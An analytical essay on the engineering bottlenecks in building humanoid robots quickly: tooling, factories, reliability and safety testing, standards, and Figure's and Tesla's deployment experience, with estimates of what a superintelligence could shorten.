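Aluminium alloys behaved differently in sand moulds than in metal ones, and the sand castings often failed Tesla's crash requirements. The specialists had to develop new alloys, control the cooling more carefully and add a heat treatment. Tesla would still need a metal mould for mass production.

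Tesla never put the one-piece underbody into production. *Tesla retreats from next-generation ‘gigacasting’ manufacturing process* (Shirouzu and Piovaccari, 2024) reports that Tesla stopped the work in autumn 2023 and kept its proven three-piece method. Two sources said Tesla stopped in order to develop a planned $25,000 car faster and avoid costly manufacturing problems. Tesla later cancelled that car. In July 2026, *A Technological Assessment* (Strano, Caroli and colleagues, 2026) still described the one-piece plan as paused.

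Foundries still make prototypes with sand moulds, even though the plan has ended. Tooling & Equipment International had worked with Tesla since 2017 and made prototype moulds for several of its vehicles, according to EVMagz. General Motors has since bought the firm, as WardsAuto confirmed with the company. The British foundry Grainger & Worrall still offers sand castings so that customers can test large designs before paying for production tools (*What Is Gigacasting?*). BMW's foundry in Landshut typically uses printed sand moulds for prototypes, according to Manufacturing Digital (2026).

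It is less certain how well a sand prototype represents the final part. Strano and colleagues cite measurements on a large General Motors casting in which samples from different places stretched by 1.4% to 7.1% before breaking. Such differences depend partly on how the metal flows and solidifies. A sand casting can show that the shape works, but the final crash evidence has to come from castings made by the production process.

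### What it costs to avoid the wait

Using standard parts avoids the time and cost of tooling for custom ones. Fictiv advises humanoid makers to use standard bearings, fasteners and connectors where they can, and to save custom parts for places where weight or a special mechanism matters. Machine Design's *On-demand ground-tooth gears*, an older article, says that developing high-precision gears from scratch can take nearly a year, while a supplier can modify its stock blanks in about two weeks at half the cost or less. The designer has to accept the sizes available, which may mean a heavier or bulkier joint. Machining a housing instead of moulding it also avoids the need for a mould, but makes every copy slow and expensive to produce.

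Soft tools, such as aluminium moulds, suit the first few hundred robots. Protolabs' *Rapid Prototyping Service* sells them from $1,500. Aluminium cuts three to five times faster than hardened steel, according to ZetarMold, but an aluminium mould lasts only 1,000 to 10,000 shots, compared with more than 500,000 for hardened steel. If a humanoid used the same moulded cover on 30 joints, one aluminium mould would supply 33 to 333 robots. That would cover the validation builds and perhaps a pilot, but switching to steel would then require another round of checks.

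Printed tools are also limited in accuracy. ExOne's sand moulds for the transmission housing were accurate to 0.3 millimetres, six times the error allowed for each part in the earlier actuator example. A foundry could still cast an actuator housing this way, but the bearing seats would need machining afterwards. Printed metal tools may offer a compromise between speed and durability. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *3D-printed metal molds poised to accelerate US auto manufacturing* describes a welding process that builds large dies close to their final shape, leaving less metal to cut away.

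Companies can also start a tool before the design is final. Ordering the steel early risks little, because the toolmaker needs to know only the rough size of the block. Cutting it early is riskier, so toolmakers leave extra steel wherever they are unsure, since removing metal later is much easier than putting it back. In one of ZetarMold's examples, the cavity turned out 0.05 millimetres too shallow, and the company deepened it and ran a new trial within four working days. Extra steel does not help if the engineers move a bearing or change the shape of the whole housing, and they may then have to scrap the tool.

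Even small corrections are hard to avoid when a robot needs many new moulds. If it has ten, and each has a 60% chance of needing a correction, the chance that all ten pass their first trial is about 1 in 10,000, assuming the faults are independent. The risk per mould would have to fall below 7% to give an even chance that none needs correcting. A superintelligence might achieve that for ordinary plastic covers, whose shrinkage toolmakers know well.

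Nearby suppliers save transport time on every round. ZetarMold estimates that moving a mould from a toolmaker to a separate moulding factory adds three to five days, so five rounds of changes could add several weeks. Denain and Rivière observe that Chinese makers of robot reducers sit in the same manufacturing clusters as their suppliers and customers, and can improve their products far faster than Japanese competitors whose partners are spread out, though they don't measure the difference. Outside such a cluster, local express suppliers usually charge more, and some companies buy the supplier. Michigan Public (2015) reported that Tesla took over a Michigan toolmaker in 2015 and became its only customer while preparing to launch a new car. General Motors paid an estimated $80 million to $100 million for the sand-casting firm.

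### Building or converting a factory

A factory takes longer to build than any of these tools. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China if demand were enormous and cost were no constraint, and that Chinese factories usually take 10 to 12 months. In most Western countries, a similar project takes two years or more. Their best example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months.

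Concrete takes as long to set in Shanghai as in Texas, so at least 15 months of the typical Western construction time isn't physically necessary. Permits, contractors, suppliers and the order of the work are likely reasons for the extra time. A superintelligence could improve the planning, but permits would depend on governments, as *AI 2027* assumes with its special economic zones.

The share of the Chinese six to nine months spent waiting is harder to estimate. The company has to put up the building, install and qualify precision equipment, develop the production process and train workers. It can train workers during construction, but it can't qualify a machine until the machine arrives. The start-up faults come after that. Kokotajlo's six months for refitting factories to make a million robots a year is therefore at the fast end of what ordinary car plants have needed for the conversion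 alone.

The first good robot doesn't need a factory on that scale. According to Denain and Rivière, the American humanoid maker Agility produces about 150 to 500 robots a year in a 70,000-square-foot plant, roughly the area of a football pitch. A company could set up a line of that size in an existing building while its engineers were still testing prototypes. The main risk would be buying specialized machines to make a joint that the engineers later redesigned.

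## Can reliability and safety testing be shortened?

A company can shorten some reliability tests by running more robots at once, and others by running parts hotter or under heavier loads. Neither method works for every kind of failure, and gradual mechanical wear is the hardest to speed up. Showing that a robot will not injure people takes even longer, because serious injuries should be very rare. Approval adds more time, but committees and governments set most of that time and could change it.

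### Random failures and robot-hours

The simplest reliability test assumes a constant failure rate, meaning that a robot is as likely to fail in its next hour when it is new as after a year of work. Electronic components that fail at random behave roughly like this. If robots fail on average once every m hours, the chance that they run for a total of T hours without a failure is:

P(no failures) = e^(−T/m)

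Only the total matters here, so 100 robots running for one hour count the same as one robot running for 100 hours.

Suppose a customer wants to be 90% confident that the mean time between failures is at least 10,000 hours. The engineers make the test long enough that a robot below this standard would have less than a 10% chance of passing. Setting e^(−T/m) equal to 1 − confidence and solving for T gives:

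T = −ln(1 − confidence) × m

For 90% confidence, −ln(0.1) is about 2.3, so the robots have to run for about 23,000 hours in total without a failure. A hundred robots running continuously would reach that total in just under ten days.

The number of hours engineers can claim from a test depends heavily on the confidence level they choose. The same ten-day test would support a claim of 10,000 hours at 90% confidence or 33,000 hours at 50%. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, a guide from an engineering software company, warns readers to be careful with estimates at 50% confidence, which engineers often quote after a test without failures.

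Good robots can also fail such a test by bad luck. A robot that averages 20,000 hours between failures, twice the requirement, has only a 32% chance of passing. It would need to average about 220,000 hours to have a 90% chance.

Some test plans therefore allow a failure but require more hours of testing. STAT T&E COE (2013), a test-planning guide for American defence programmes, describes an imaginary drone that must average 100 hours between failures. The testers fly it for 300 hours and accept it if it fails no more than once, which gives 80% confidence that it meets the requirement. A drone that averages 200 hours would still fail this test 44% of the time. A superintelligence could save time by designing robots that exceed the requirement by a large margin, since fewer of them would have to repeat the test.

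For a robot with 30 joints to average 10,000 hours between failures, each joint would have to average 300,000 hours, even if nothing else ever failed. Engineers can start testing whether the joints meet that target before the first complete robot exists. With a thousand joints on test stands, this would take about four weeks.

### Wear appears only with age

A product's failure rate is constant only in the middle of its life. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, explains that failure rates usually start high and fall for several weeks to a few months as weak units break. They then stay level for a long time and rise again as parts wear out, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. A ten-day test ends during the early period, long before wear-out.

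The Weibull distribution can describe a gearbox that becomes more likely to fail as it ages:

P(failed by age t) = 1 − e^(−(t/α)^γ)

Here α is the age by which 63% of the gearboxes have failed, and γ determines how the failure rate changes with age. The rate is constant if γ is 1 and rises with the square of the age if γ is 3.

Suppose α is 5,000 hours, γ is 3 and each of 100 robots has one such gearbox. The chance that any gearbox wears out during a 230-hour test is about 1%. The robots would almost certainly pass, yet nearly two thirds of the gearboxes would break within seven months of continuous work.

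Five robots running for 4,600 hours each would also collect 23,000 robot-hours, with a 98% chance that at least one gearbox would wear out. But that test would take more than six months, and adding robots would not make any gearbox reach 4,600 hours sooner.

Tests with few failures also give imprecise results, no matter how many units engineers test, so a very reliable robot is harder to evaluate than an unreliable one. NIST points out that engineers learn more from a test in which five of 10 units fail than from one in which two of 1,000 do.

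Design changes add to the problem, because hours run before a change only test the older design. In one of NIST's examples, a system whose reliability was improving failed seven times in the first half of a 1,500-hour test and three times in the second. It averaged one failure every 150 hours over the whole test, but one every 250 hours in the second half.

Changing a gear restarts the life test for wear from zero, as in the first actuator example. The hours already run on the motor may still count, provided the new gear does not change the motor's load or temperature.

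### Making parts age faster

An accelerated life test raises heat, load or vibration to reproduce long use in a short time. NIST requires the harsher test to produce the same failures as normal use, only sooner. The acceleration factor is the lifetime in normal use divided by the lifetime in the test.

For heat, engineers often use the Arrhenius formula:

acceleration factor = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

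The activation energy Eₐ, in electronvolts (eV), is the energy barrier the ageing process has to overcome. Boltzmann's constant k is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvin.

Suppose the electronics in an actuator run at 40°C (313 K) in normal use and at 85°C (358 K) in the test. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, they age about 26 times as fast in the test. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, would then represent about 26,000 hours of use, which is the three years of day-and-night work assumed in Todd's cost estimates.

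The activation energy depends on the material and the type of failure. NIST gives a typical range from 0.3 or 0.4 eV to 1.5 eV or more, and the calculated speed-up from testing at a higher temperature changes enormously over that range.

| Activation energy | Acceleration from 40°C to 85°C | Use represented by a 1,000-hour test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 4 times | 4,000 hours |
| 0.5 eV | 10 times | 10,000 hours |
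| 0.7 eV | 26 times | 26,000 hours |
| 1.0 eV | 105 times | 105,000 hours |

If engineers assume an activation energy of 0.7 eV and the true value is 0.5 eV, they will overestimate the part's life by a factor of about two and a half. They can measure the activation energy by testing batches at several temperatures at once, but the coolest batch takes much longer to fail.

The Arrhenius formula suits chemical reactions and diffusion, which cause many electronic failures. Cracks from repeated heating and cooling need a different model. When a joint warms up, its circuit board and components expand by different amounts, and the strain gradually cracks the solder. In the Coffin–Manson model, with the typical values that NIST gives and leaving out the effect of the peak temperature, the number of cycles before failure is proportional to:

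(cycles per day)^(1/3) ÷ (temperature swing)²

Suppose an actuator normally warms and cools by 40 degrees twice a day, and a test swings it by 80 degrees 16 times a day. Doubling the swing cuts the number of cycles the solder survives to a quarter. That number also rises with the cube root of the cycling rate, so cycling eight times as often doubles it, to half the number in normal use. Because those cycles also happen eight times as often, the solder cracks in one-sixteenth of the time.

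Mechanical parts usually allow less acceleration. The life of a ball bearing falls roughly with the cube of its load, so 50% more load shortens it by a factor of about 3.4. A bearing that would last 5,000 hours could fail after about nine weeks of continuous testing instead of 30. Continuous testing also builds up hours three times as fast as customers who use the robot eight hours a day, but it saves no time for a robot meant to work day and night.

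Too much stress in a test causes failures that customers would never see. Grease that stays in place at 60°C may run out of the gearbox at 120°C, and a plastic part may soften. A large overload may snap a gear tooth that normal loads would slowly wear away. Engineers could then spend weeks fixing the wrong fault.

Accelerated tests can also hide faults. Gears that turn quickly may build up a thicker oil film between their teeth, which protects them from wear. A robot's joints often move slowly under heavy load and keep reversing, so a test that only speeds up the motion may miss the damage this causes.

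Each type of failure also has its own acceleration factor. At 85°C, the electronics might age 26 times as fast while the gear teeth wear at almost the normal rate, so engineers can't multiply the whole actuator's test hours by 26. NIST recommends separating the types of failure and describes a way to check whether a part fails in the same way at every stress level. If it does, γ should stay the same, so a different γ at the highest stress suggests that another type of failure has begun.

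### How much use would prove a robot safe?

Testing for frequent errors can be quick. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that a better robot makes fewer than one mistake in a million movements, engineers would need about three million movements without a mistake. A hundred robots could make that many in three days, although repeating one task would not show how the robots handle others.

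Serious injuries are a much harder case, as research on driverless cars shows. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

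That figure is the lowest because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to measure the cars' failure rate to within 20% and to show that it was 20% lower than the human rate.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
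| Failure rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Failure rate 20% better than people's | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A larger fleet would need less time. With 10,000 cars, the 12.5 years would shrink to about six and a half weeks. But the company would have to put 10,000 cars on public roads before it knew whether they were safe.

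The same arithmetic applies to humanoids. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a robot will seriously injure someone less than once in 10 million hours. The company would need about 30 million hours without such an injury, which would take 1,000 robots more than three years of continuous running.

Real fleets have much less experience. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours. If they had seriously injured nobody in that time, the company could claim with 95% confidence only that such injuries happen less than once in about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of one person's full-time work. Agility's earlier models also had to stay behind barriers, so their record is weak evidence about the new Digit 5, which the company designed to work near people without barriers.

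#### Combining different kinds of evidence

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by driving alone. They called for other methods, including accelerated tests, simulation, trials of particular scenarios and limited pilot projects. Developers of driverless cars now combine the results of such methods in a safety case, a structured argument that lists the hazards, explains how the design controls each one and gives the evidence. Simulation is especially useful for rare events. A child will rarely run in front of a test car, but engineers can simulate this thousands of times at different speeds and distances, then use track and road tests to check that the simulation is realistic.

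In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher argues that the RAND calculation is based only on how many miles a car has driven without an accident. The researcher and colleagues instead asked how much safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, since nobody would develop a car without first taking many precautions.

As a simplified example, suppose a robot injures someone either once in 10 million hours or, if it has a hidden flaw, once in a million hours. The safer version is about two and a half times as likely to run for a million hours without injuring anyone. After such a run, engineers who were 50% sure they had the safer version should be 71% sure, and engineers who were 90% sure should be 96% sure.

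A superintelligence could therefore shorten safety testing by giving engineers good reasons for confidence before the robot starts work, but it would be difficult to show that this confidence is justified. The researcher warns that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that people still claim high levels of safety from far too little evidence. Later work by the group also covers changes to the car or its use. Such changes matter just as much for robots that get new hands or move from a warehouse to a hospital.

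### Standards and approval

ISO published *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the new version of Part 1 of its industrial-arm standard ISO 10218, in February 2025. Its European edition replaces one from 2011. The revision moves the rules for people and robots sharing a workspace into the main requirements, according to aiplusinfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*. The new version does not cover consumer products or robots in places open to the public.

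The revision was published two and a half years after the August 2022 due date listed in ISO's catalogue.

ISO 25785-1, the safety standard for industrial mobile robots that balance actively, was a working draft in June 2025. A year later it was a committee draft under consultation, with a wider vote and final approval still to come. Novanta's timeline implies that it will be finished in mid-2028, but a delay as long as the one for ISO 10218 would push that to about the end of 2030.

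Even then, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A second part will deal with how companies install and use these robots. Home and service robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, so the same humanoid may need to meet different requirements in a factory and in a care home. The new edition of ISO 13482 was still awaiting final approval when experts prepared the guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

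The European Union's new machinery regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, before these standards are ready. European law does not generally require manufacturers to follow such standards, but a published standard gives them a recognised way to show that a machine meets the law. Without one, each company has to do more of the work of showing this itself.

Companies can deploy robots earlier if they keep them behind barriers. They then need much less evidence about how the robots behave near people, and can accumulate operating hours while they develop the rest of the safety case. Barriers become impractical for large fleets. In Claims Journal's report, Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls. The Digit 5 instead uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and it stops or sits down if necessary. Testers would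 have to check how often it fails to detect someone, how quickly it stops and where it might fall.

Most of the time spent writing a standard goes to reaching agreement. According to Novanta, the group working on ISO 25785-1 meets for several days at a time, and smaller groups revise the text between meetings. A superintelligence could write a good draft in minutes, but manufacturers and national committees would still want to examine it and might disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

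Part of the delay may also come from missing evidence. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered standards. A committee can't set a sensible limit until someone has measured how badly a falling humanoid can hurt a person.

Governments can move faster when they want to. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that China aims to have these standards by 2028. 周 and 张's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), also from Xinhua, reports that in December the industry ministry allowed one week for comments on plans for mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. The comments concern whether to start work on the standards, so writing them will take longer.

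*AI 2027* assumes that governments waive such delays in special economic zones. They could accept a company's own tests or let robots work without any approval. But the gearbox in the earlier example would still wear out at 5,000 hours, and without a life test, the company and its workers would discover the fault during use.

### What a superintelligence could add

A better understanding of how parts fail would help most at the start. A superintelligence could study old test records, work out which part of a new joint was likely to fail first and choose the stress that would reveal the problem fastest. It could also design the joint with a stronger bearing. Because a bearing's life depends on the cube of its load, one that can carry 26% more should last about twice as long under the same load. The joint would be a little heavier, but engineers wouldn't need to know as precisely when the bearing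 would fail.

Better sensors could detect wear before anything breaks. Engineers can already measure vibration, motor current, metal particles in the grease and the free play between gear teeth. Suppose the free play in a gearbox starts at 1 arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), and the gearbox counts as worn out at 5. If it wears steadily and lasts 5,000 hours, the free play will have grown by 0.4 arcminutes after 500 hours. With a measurement accurate to 0.04 arcminutes, engineers could estimate the rate of wear to within about 10% after three weeks of continuous running, instead of waiting 30 weeks for the gearbox to wear out.

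This works only if the wear remains steady. A hardened gear may wear much faster once its hard surface layer is gone, and a fatigue crack can be almost impossible to detect for most of a part's life. A superintelligence might find earlier signs of both, but it would have to watch some gears until they failed to learn which signs were reliable.

Companies can also sell a robot before its life test ends if they replace parts early. Suppose a gearbox has run for 2,000 hours in a laboratory and the company promises to replace customers' gearboxes after 1,500 hours. A customer who uses the robot eight hours a day will reach that limit in about six months. By then, the laboratory gearboxes will have run for 6,500 hours if they last that long, so a fault that occurs at 5,000 hours would appear in the laboratory first. The life test would delay the first sale by 12 weeks instead of 30, but the company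 would have to make more repairs.

The size of the fleet affects how acceptable those repairs are. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Timothy Lee says an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could manage with robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. He doesn't think this would work for the millions of robots that a whole economy needs.

A regulator would still need evidence that did not depend entirely on trusting the AI. If the same system designed the robot, predicted its failures and wrote the safety case, one mistaken assumption could affect all three. Independent inspectors would want to test robots from the production line, since even a perfectly designed robot can be built with bad gears. They would also want to trigger the emergency stop themselves and get customers' reports of injuries and near misses. Kalra and Paddock recommend rules that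 regulators can revise as such results come in, which could let a robot start in restricted areas and work closer to people later.

Inspectors could also test the AI's predictions, much as TÜV SÜD audited BMW's crash simulations. They would choose tests without warning, have the AI predict each result, and then run the tests. If it got 22 out of 22 right, they could be 90% confident that it was right at least 90% of the time on tests of that kind. Showing with the same confidence that it was right at least 99% of the time would take 230 correct predictions in a row. A large laboratory could run hundreds of short tests at once, such as falls and emergency stops. Predictions about wear would take longest to check, because the inspectors would have to wait for a gearbox to reach the predicted age.

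## What do robot makers learn only by building and deploying?

Robot makers find out from real work which part of a robot fails first, and from production which parts they can't assemble reliably. Engineers already understood most of the physics behind these faults, such as that cables break when they bend too often and motors overheat in tight spaces, but they didn't know from this which part of a new humanoid would give the most trouble. Fixing that part can also be slow. Tesla has known for more than a year that the hand is the hardest part of its robot, and it is still trying to make one that lasts.

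### Figure's robots at a BMW plant

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes what the company learned during its second humanoid's 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina. The robots, called Figure 02, picked sheet-metal parts out of racks and bins and placed them on a fixture, where industrial arms welded them. They had two seconds to set the parts down within 5 millimetres of the right position. Figure delivered the first robots within six months of getting Figure 02 running, and within ten months the robots were working on the live assembly line every weekday.

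The robots in the BMW deployment ran for more than 1,250 hours, equivalent to about six months of ten-hour shifts, five days a week. The robot in Todd's cost estimates works for 26,000 hours. The deployment could therefore expose faults that appear early or often, but not a gearbox that wears out at 5,000 hours.

The forearm failed more often than any other part of the hardware. It has to move in three directions, and its components are packed into a small space where heat builds up. A circuit board inside it passed messages between the robot's main computer and the wrist actuators, and some of the cables moved with the joint. For the next robot, Figure 03, the engineers removed both the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist's motor controller directly to the main computer.

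Figure doesn't say how many forearms failed or what broke. Heat, a worn cable or a loose connector could have been the cause, and engineers understand all three. Figure made the new design public in October 2025, 14 months after it introduced Figure 02. Redesigning the wrist electronics probably took much less time, but the change came as part of a new robot.

Figure's account gives targets for the robots' reliability but not the results. The targets were to load three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human help during a shift. The totals suggest that the robots spent much of their running time waiting or testing. They averaged about 72 parts an hour, while a robot that met the target of three parts every 84 seconds without a break would load about 129.

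### Tesla's hands and forearms

Tesla has had more trouble, and for longer. It announced its humanoid, Optimus, in 2021 and showed a working prototype the next year. On an investor call that Teslarati covered in October 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained that most of the motors that move the fingers are in the forearm, much like the muscles in a human arm. According to Dolphin Research's summary of the call, the motors in the hand and forearm were harder to engineer than the rest of the robot combined.

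By then Tesla had tried one redesign. Earlier in 2025 it had secured parts for more than 1,000 robots and built quite a few. Electrek reported that these robots moved batteries around Tesla's workshops less than half as efficiently as human workers. Tesla told its suppliers that the joint motors overheated, the hands could carry too little, the transmission parts didn't last long and battery life was limited. The redesign was likely to delay Tesla's plans by at least two months.

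The hands then delayed the whole robot. Drew reported in *Why Hands Are a Handful for Tesla's Humanoid Robots* that some mostly complete robots were sitting unused because they had no hands or lower forearms. In October, TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025) described a temporary halt in assembly and a growing stock of these unfinished robots. Tesla had hoped to build 5,000 robots that year but lowered its target to 2,000, according to heise online's *Optimus Bot*.

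A year later the hand was still the main hardware problem. In September 2026, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported on the production of a newer version, V3, citing people familiar with the work. *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week* (Gil, 2026) relates that the hands could not withstand sustained use and that some of their touch sensors were unreliable. Tesla has developed a replaceable glove that contains the sensors and plans to use it in next year's model. The sensors may not last longer in the glove, but a failure costs less to fix because a worker can replace the glove and keep the hand.

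On an investor call on 21 October, a Tesla engineer said the hand and some custom gears were the parts of the design still changing. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports Musk's explanation that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and that a robot cannot heal as human skin does. Tesla also has to make sure the robot does not wear out after a month of use. Musk expects to solve these problems and start delivering robots to other companies around the end of 2027. *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 4 December) reports that he gave a similar date for large-scale production.

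On this schedule, Tesla will make its first delivery to a customer about two and a half years after it complained to suppliers about weak hands. The hands may not be the only reason it takes that long, since Tesla is also still working on the robot's AI.

Musk's predicted dates for Optimus have been unreliable. IT之家's *曝特斯拉Optimus产量扩至原有规模约10倍，规模化量产难题仍未解决* (2026) reports that in 2022 he thought the robot could be ready for production in 2023. Tangermann's *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (2026) reports that in January 2025 he predicted about 10,000 robots by the end of that year, many of them doing useful things. A year later he admitted that none were doing useful things. A chief executive has commercial reasons to promise early dates, so the missed dates reflect optimism as well as engineering difficulty.

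| Fault | Where it appeared | Time to a fix | Was the physics known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02's forearm | Daily work at BMW | Came with the next robot, 14 months after Figure 02 | Yes, if heat or moving cables were the cause |
| Overheating joint motors in Optimus | Robots built by mid-2025 | Redesign expected to cost at least two months | Yes |
| Short-lived transmission parts in Optimus | Robots built by mid-2025 | Custom gears still a concern in October 2026 | The causes of wear, but not the exact life of a new gear |
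| Unreliable touch sensors in Optimus | V3 robots, 2026 | Replaceable glove planned for 2027 | Partly, since soft, sensitive skins have little history of hard use |
| Misaligned parts on the Optimus line | Rising output, summer 2026 | Still a problem in September | Yes |

### The time between generations

Several of these fixes had to wait for a new version of the robot, so the time between hardware generations roughly measures how fast makers improve their designs. The dates in the table are when the makers first showed each robot in public, except for Tesla's V3.

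| Maker | Earlier robot | Later robot | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Figure 02, August 2024 | Figure 03, October 2025 | 14 months |
| Tesla | First Optimus prototype, September 2022 | Optimus Gen 2, December 2023 | 14 months |
| Tesla | Optimus Gen 2, December 2023 | V3 in production, mid-2026 | About 30 months |
| Boston Dynamics | Electric Atlas prototype, April 2024 | Atlas product version, January 2026 | 21 months |

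Hardware start-ups in Looney and colleagues' interviews typically needed 19 weeks for one prototype, about a third of fourteen months. A generation therefore probably includes several rounds of prototypes, and makers can improve single parts between generations. For example, Tesla showed an intermediate version in 2025 with what seemed to be mannequin hands.

The longest interval in the table ends with a robot on a production line, and the 14-month ones end with a public showing. Tesla's gap may have grown partly because preparing a robot for production takes longer than preparing one for a demonstration. Even V3 is not the version Tesla means to sell. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the version for sale has to meet stricter standards of durability and reliability.

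No maker has published how much of these intervals its engineers spent thinking, so the table can't show how much time a faster designer would save. It does show the pace that well-funded human teams have reached. At 14 months each, three more generations would take three and a half years.

### Learning from a new production line

Start-up faults, which appear when a new product or machine first runs in production, come more from the factory than from the robot. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), and when Musk discussed its production line earlier in 2026, no factory had yet mass-produced any of the parts unique to the robot. Electrek quotes him as saying that production would move only as fast as "the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part", and that nobody could predict which part that would be. *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab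 and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in January he also linked the speed of a production ramp to the number of new parts and steps.

Tesla raised output from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August. At several stations, including those for hands and joints, the equipment that holds the parts did not always line them up precisely, so more robots needed repairs after assembly. 中财网's *特斯拉Optimus新消息* (2026) explains that the parts are much smaller than car parts and need more precise assembly. Some of the new tooling and automation was unreliable. Workers still manually install more than 100 screws and other small parts in each hand and forearm. Some suppliers that had made good prototype parts struggled when Tesla ordered more.

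The problems a supplier will have at high volume are hard to find while building prototypes. A workshop making 20 gears can measure each one and discard the bad ones. When it makes thousands a week, cutting tools wear, batches of steel vary and several machines have to produce the same gear. On the October 2025 call, Tesla's managers said they would not freeze the hardware design before production, because some manufacturing problems become visible only once production starts.

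The Fremont line also partly tests the six months that Kokotajlo allowed for refitting factories to make a million robots a year. Tesla stopped making two car models at Fremont in early May 2026 and used the space for Optimus. By 21 October, it had installed most of a line designed for a million robots a year and had begun early production. Human engineers did this in less than six months, although they must have planned the line and ordered much of the equipment earlier.

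Reaching the intended rate is taking longer. Musk expects it to take at least another year because parts of the design are still changing. On an earlier call, he warned Tesla investors that output would stay low for a long time at first because the parts were so new. A superintelligence would therefore save little time by installing machines faster. To save more, it would have to supply a finished hand design, and parts and fixtures that worked almost immediately.

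#### The Model 3

Tesla had already struggled to launch a more conventional product, the Model 3 car. In mid-2017 it planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of the year. It built only 260 in the whole third quarter, and first made 5,000 in a week at the end of June 2018, six months late.

Musk told investors in November 2017 that the worst delays came from the automated line for battery modules in Nevada. A contractor's work on part of the line had fallen short, and Tesla had to rewrite the software and redo much of the machinery. At the car plant in Fremont, Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts that did not work. Musk said in April 2018 that the company had automated too much and called this his mistake. Tesla then added a simpler assembly line in a large tent, which it put up within weeks.

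One robot at the battery factory had to lay fibreglass mats on top of the battery packs, but it was bad at picking up such soft material. As Musk told investors in May 2018, Tesla eventually asked whether the cars needed the mats. The engineers compared the noise inside a car with and without them, found no difference and removed the mats.

A better designer could probably have avoided much of this. Engineers already knew that robots struggle with soft, floppy materials, and the noise test needed only a car and two microphones. A superintelligence could also have written the line's software faster, and before anyone built the conveyor system, it might have noticed that the design was too complicated. But it would have needed to question the need for the mats early enough to change the line.

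Tesla seems to have learned from its experience with a car line, since it leaves the small parts of Optimus's hands to human workers, but it still has start-up faults in 2026. Engineers can learn from a car line not to automate everything, but they can't learn from it where a new fixture will hold a finger joint slightly crooked.

### Why the laboratory misses problems

Machines that work well in the development laboratory often fail soon after they reach a factory. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) examined 27 such problems in new process machines to find out how people identified them and why they had not found them sooner.

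In one case from this research, a machine that placed components on circuit boards used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. The camera worked in the laboratory, where the developers tested it with sample boards from the factory that were all green. In the factory, the machine sometimes failed because some boards were light yellow, and the metal did not stand out clearly against them.

The factory's staff had always known that the boards varied in colour, but they did not know that this mattered to the camera. The developers knew what the camera needed but had no reason to suspect the variation. Preventing the fault required someone to connect these two facts, not to discover any new physics.

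*The Problem-Solving Process*, a later account of trial and error that cites the study, explains that developers have to prototype the place where a product will work as well as the product itself. The mistake here was an inaccurate prototype of the factory, which included the sample boards. Testing a humanoid on a clean, level laboratory floor repeats the mistake if the customer's floor is oily.

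A superintelligence with access to the factory's records could make such connections far more often than separate teams of people do. It would also have the patience to ask hundreds of questions about boards, floors and lighting. The records might still lack the answer, because people seldom write down facts that have never mattered. A camera in the factory would have recorded the yellow boards, so sensors installed before a machine arrives could replace some of the learning that now happens after it arrives.

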